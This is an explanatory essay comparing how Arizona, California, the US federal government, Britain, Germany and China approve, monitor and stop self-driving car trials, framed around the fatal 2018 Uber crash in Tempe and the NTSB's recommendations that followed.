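Uber did not need the State of Arizona's approval to test its cars in Tempe. Because the cars had safety drivers, Uber needed little more than registration, insurance and a licensed person at the wheel. On March 1, 2018, 17 days before the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, Governor Doug Ducey signed an order that set conditions for cars with no driver, but a company could meet them with a written statement that its cars would obey traffic law and stop safely if they failed. The state did not ask how Uber supervised its safety drivers, and it collected no regular reports. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, when the company had already stopped voluntarily.

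Other governments require more. They differ in what a company must show before it starts testing, who checks that evidence, what the company must report afterwards and who can stop the cars.

| System | Shown beforehand | Who checks | Reported afterwards | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona in 2018, with a safety driver | Insurance, registration, a licensed driver | Nobody | Nothing regular | The governor |
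| California in 2026 | Test miles at each stage and a safety case | The DMV, which may consult outside experts | Crashes, mileage, system failures, stranded cars, hard braking | The DMV, fully or in part |
| United States, federal | The maker's own certificate that the vehicle meets federal standards | Nobody in advance | Crashes | NHTSA, through recalls |
| Great Britain, trials without passengers | Nothing, though a voluntary code expects a safety case | Nobody | Nothing fixed, though the code encourages data sharing | Police and courts, under ordinary traffic law |
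| Great Britain, driverless passenger services | An application for a permit | A national agency, with local consent | Whatever the permit requires | The national agency |

### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

In its final report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised Arizona for having no application process focused on safety, and for not creating one after Herzberg died. In letters dated December 11, 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked the state to require an application before any test, including a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and measures to prevent crashes or make them less severe. A group of experts would evaluate the application before the state issued a permit. The NTSB also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who run licensing departments, to urge every state to do the same.

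The National Transportation Safety Board asked NHTSA to require every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which was voluntary at the time. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate these assessments on an ongoing basis and decide whether the companies' safeguards were adequate, including their monitoring of safety drivers.

The NTSB can only make recommendations, and neither Arizona nor the federal government fully followed them. Arizona put its rules into a statute in 2021. A company that wants to run cars with no driver must give the state a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that its cars meet certain conditions. The statute does not provide for a group of experts to review a trial before it starts. NHTSA began requiring crash reports in 2021 but had not made the self-assessments compulsory by January 2025, when it proposed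 a voluntary national review programme.

The application that the NTSB wanted would have required Uber to describe its measures against inattention and severe crashes. Uber would have had to explain that it put one person in each car, seldom checked the recordings and had switched off Volvo's emergency braking. A reviewer could have objected to that combination without understanding the software. But Uber also had a rule against phone use, which would have looked good in an application although it did little in practice. A review of documents therefore works only if someone later checks that the company is doing what it wrote.

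### California's three stages

California bars cars from driving themselves on public roads except as the state's rules allow, according to a January 2026 draft from the California DMV. A company needs separate permits for supervised testing, driverless testing and deployment, which includes charging passengers.

California's current rules date from April 2026. The formal draft came out a year earlier, followed by a public hearing and two more rounds of comments, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*. The best-known change allows heavy trucks, which the state had previously excluded. They must complete 500,000 test miles at each stage, ten times the figure for cars. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the deployment half of the new rules, a truck company may drive up to 400,000 of those miles in other states if it also files the reports California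 requires for them.

These distances are too short to prove much about safety. A company that drives 50,000 miles without a crash has shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that its cars crash less than once in about 17,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about once in 526,000 miles. The rules do not require the miles to be free of crashes. At its recent pace, Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in a little over two hours. The threshold is better understood as a way to keep out companies with almost no experience.

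The decision therefore depends mainly on the safety case. It must cover equipment faults, the safety of the artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, how the company runs its fleet, and hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, including those from design errors like the one in Tempe. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts, but the requirements set no maximum crash rate, so approval depends on whether officials find the argument convincing. The company must also certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe, though the state can refuse to accept that judgement.

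A company that already has a deployment permit must apply again when it wants to change its vehicles' operating limits. It has to update the safety case and, for cars, drive another 25,000 test miles across the intended operating conditions. A car that wrongly enters a closed freeway lane once every 500,000 miles on average would have a 95 percent chance of completing the 25,000 miles without making that error.

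The 2026 rules are stronger on oversight after approval. Companies must report mileage, hard braking and cars that get stuck, as well as system failures. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or weather. This is useful because a regulator that can only shut down an entire service may hesitate to do so. California's order against Waymo's freeway driving, for instance, left the company's city service running.

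Cities have less power than the state. A company must send local authorities a list of the roads its cars will use, along with the starting date and hours, but it does not need their consent. During an emergency, local officials can declare an area closed to the cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. From 2028, cities will also be able to impose fines of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). A company that carries passengers must separately meet the requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

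The truck rules may not survive in their present form. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) reports that the California branch of the Teamsters, a union representing many truck drivers, sued over the rules in August. Days later, the state issued its first truck-testing permits to the developers Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

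### Federal law and the states

In the United States, the federal agency NHTSA traditionally sets standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and write traffic law. An automated driving system is both part of the vehicle and its driver, so either level of government can claim authority over it or leave it to the other.

NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency can order a recall if a defect turns up later. Those standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, so a company that fits its software to an ordinary car can begin testing without asking NHTSA for permission. California's form reflects this gap. On it, companies certify that their automated driving system meets federal standards, "if any".

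A car built without a steering wheel or pedals may break standards written for human drivers, and its maker may need an exemption. Federal law has long capped one common type of exemption at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. As a result, federal regulators can scrutinize a missing steering wheel more closely before a trial than the software that replaces the driver.

This may change. In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That month, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Its supporters say it would set national standards to stop the cars from interfering with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced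 by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

Federal standards would give bystanders in every state some protection, but they could also take powers away from stricter states. Existing law bars a state from keeping a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal safety standard covers. If NHTSA regulated how a car must respond to road works, a company could argue that California may no longer demand its own proof that the car responds correctly. The state could reply that it is regulating who may use its roads, not setting a vehicle standard, and the courts would have to decide.

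In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems. States would have kept control of registration, insurance and traffic law. The bill would also have made companies submit safety assessments to NHTSA, which the NTSB recommended two years later. It stalled in the Senate, though later bills have revived parts of it. The bill would have benefited bystanders in Arizona if NHTSA had reviewed the assessments carefully. In California it would probably have replaced a regulator that must approve a trial before it starts with one that usually acts after something has gone wrong.

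### Britain and the London trials

Britain has a detailed new law for driverless services but almost no special permission system for trials. Simon Connick, an official at the Department for Transport, explained the rules to the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the city's mayor, in *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (2026). He said a company may test on public roads without a special permit if it obeys existing traffic law and does not carry passengers. Someone with the right driving licence must always be ready, able and willing to take control. A government code of practice adds that the company should train these people, write a safety case and work with local authorities. The code is not binding, but after a crash a court may consider whether the company followed it.

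Waymo was testing about 100 cars in London in the summer of 2026, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Give TfL full control over driverless taxi trials, ministers urged*. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had no say in whether these tests could happen.

Passenger services without a driver come under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Since May 15, 2026, companies have been able to apply for a permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, a national body that can also vary, suspend or withdraw it. In London the agency needs TfL's consent. Under the full Act, due to take effect in the second half of 2027, authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Nobody has a crash rate for such drivers, so officials will need another way to judge whether a car meets the standard. The London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs?* points out that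 much of the detail will come in later regulations.

No company had applied for a driverless permit by mid-October 2026 (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*). Uber and the British developer Wayve used an older route. In August, TfL approved a year-long trial of up to 15 supervised cars (London Assembly, 2026, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*). The cars have private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

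In October the London Assembly Transport Committee objected, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), that the city gets one chance to consent to a driverless service and no say over testing. The committee wanted the government to give Transport for London the power to grant permits. It doubted that safety results from American cities would hold on London's more complex roads, and had not yet heard enough evidence to conclude that the city should welcome the cars. In a YouGov poll for the committee, 42 percent of Londoners opposed introducing them and 29 percent supported it.

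The government argues that national control applies the same safety standards everywhere and puts the necessary expertise in one place. This is a persuasive reason to assess the software nationally, since every city would otherwise have to do it separately. But local officials know more about which streets the cars should use and at what hours, so the argument is weaker for those decisions. TfL can try to negotiate limits on streets and hours before it consents, but its strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the committee that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street".

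A single consent also comes too early, because TfL has to give it before the service starts, when it has the least evidence from its own roads. The company may later change the software and add cars. A power to reduce the service after repeated failures would protect bystanders more than the initial decision, and TfL could have it without taking over the whole permit system.

Approval in the British system also depends mainly on whether a test car carries passengers. Only a car that does needs special approval, but someone crossing the road faces much the same risk either way. Passengers do need protection, but unlike bystanders, they have chosen to take part. Deliveries raise the same problem. *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* describes a possible loophole that would let companies run driverless shopping and food deliveries without TfL's approval.

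### Germany and China

The European Union regulates the finished car more closely than the United States does. Its Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how national authorities approve fully automated vehicles before manufacturers can sell them. The authorities assess the manufacturer's safety documents and safety management system, and the vehicle must pass tests. Manufacturers must then report serious safety problems that appear in use. Countries can still decide how these vehicles may operate in local traffic, and they also largely set their own rules for testing prototypes.

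Germany requires prior approval both for testing prototypes and for running finished driverless cars. Under its Road Traffic Act, a prototype with automated or autonomous functions may use public roads only with a test permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, only for testing, and under constant supervision. For a finished driverless car, the same authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area where it may run. This division would address much of London's complaint, because national experts assess the vehicle while more local officials decide where it may go.

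China's national rules of 2021, issued by three ministries, gave local governments a larger part in the trials. Before a company could use chosen public roads, it had to pass tests on a closed course and submit a safety declaration, which provincial or city authorities had to confirm. To carry passengers or goods in a demonstration, the cars first needed at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of road testing in the same area, without a traffic offence or an at-fault crash. The company had 24 hours to report any crash that killed or seriously injured someone.

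China's requirement of a thousand kilometres (620 miles) is about an eightieth of California's, and neither distance can show that a car is safe. In China, though, the distance counts only if the car has committed no offences and had no crashes for which it was to blame. California's mileage requirement has no such condition, although officials see the crash reports and can refuse a permit because of them.

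### The case for approval beforehand

The simplest argument for prior approval is that a recall or a lawsuit cannot undo a death. The threat of penalties can still make companies careful, but it works poorly when a company underestimates the risk of killing someone, as Uber seems to have done. Uber believed, or at least acted as if it believed, that one person could reliably correct the software's mistakes.

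Companies also judge their own readiness under pressure from investors and competitors. Their engineers know the car best, but they have spent years working on it, and their employer loses money while it waits. An outsider hasn't worked on the car and doesn't lose money if the trial is delayed. The people who bear the risk can't judge whether the car is ready, since they rarely know what evidence the company has.

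One objection is that regulators have no good test to apply. In the Mcity tests, the situations the software passed depended on how the researchers chose the cases. If an official test were that sensitive to the choice of cases, a pass would mean little, but it could still falsely reassure people or help a company defend itself in court. A department that licenses drivers may also struggle to assess a safety case with thousands of pages about neural networks.

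This objection is strong against an official certificate that a new car drives safely, but much weaker against official approval of the arrangements for a supervised trial. Without judging the software, an inspector can check whether the emergency brake is on, how long safety drivers work, who watches the recordings and how quickly the company acts on what they show. The company could also be required to test its drivers with deliberate faults on a closed track and show the inspector how many they miss. Prior approval is therefore easiest to do well for supervised testing, yet Britain leaves such testing to a voluntary code and Arizona left it to the company.

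### Trials that move elsewhere

Supporters of light rules also argue that strict ones drive trials away, as happened in California. In December 2016 Uber put 16 self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a California testing permit, which cost $150. It argued that it did not need one because a person was monitoring each car. When the state cancelled the cars' registrations, Uber sent them to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them. Fifteen months later one of the company's test cars killed Herzberg.

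Driverless trucking likewise advanced in Texas while California effectively barred it, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The trade site CarrierAtlas counts at least 26 other states that allow testing under less prescriptive rules than California's.

These cases show that one state's rules can shift risk to people in another, which is more a reason for a national minimum than for light rules everywhere. Congress could require every company to have an approved plan for supervising its trials and still let states ask for more. The 2017 bill would also have set a maximum, by stopping states from adding their own rules on how the cars perform. With only a minimum, companies would still face different requirements in different states, which adds expense when a truck crosses several in a day, but they could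 no longer escape review by moving.

### Whether stricter permission reduces harm

There is very little evidence on whether stricter permit rules make trials safer, and the two best-known failures suggest opposite answers. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, which required almost nothing of companies, but a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after the company had passed each of California's permit stages. California's 2016 rules might not have saved Herzberg either, since the state could grant a permit without inspecting how a company monitored its safety drivers.

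Waymo's driverless cars had fewer injury crashes per mile in Austin than in Los Angeles, although Texas required much less of the company than California did for most of that time. The comparison is rough because the streets differ, so it does not show that California's rules made the cars more dangerous. It suggests only that the local permit system matters little for a company that uses much the same software and methods everywhere. The rules matter most for careless companies, which publish the least.

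The power to stop a trial has the clearest benefit. When California suspended Cruise and took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways, it ended the exposure to a known danger, at least for a time. Nobody can count the injuries this prevented, but the way it reduces risk is simple enough to trust. The benefit of approval in advance is harder to show, because nobody can identify which crashes refusing or improving a trial has prevented.

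Raw incident counts can also mislead, because a state that requires more reporting will record more incidents, and its strict rules may then seem to cause them.

States with strict and light rules could be compared better if those with lighter rules collected test mileage, as California now does. Crash reports already exist for the whole country. Analysts would also have to compare similar roads and similar stages of testing. Suppose supervised test cars under light rules crash as often as human drivers, about 190 times per 100 million miles, and strict rules halve that rate. A study would need roughly 26 million miles under each kind of rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. California's test cars drive that far in about three years. A comparison of deaths would need about 4.5 billion miles under each.
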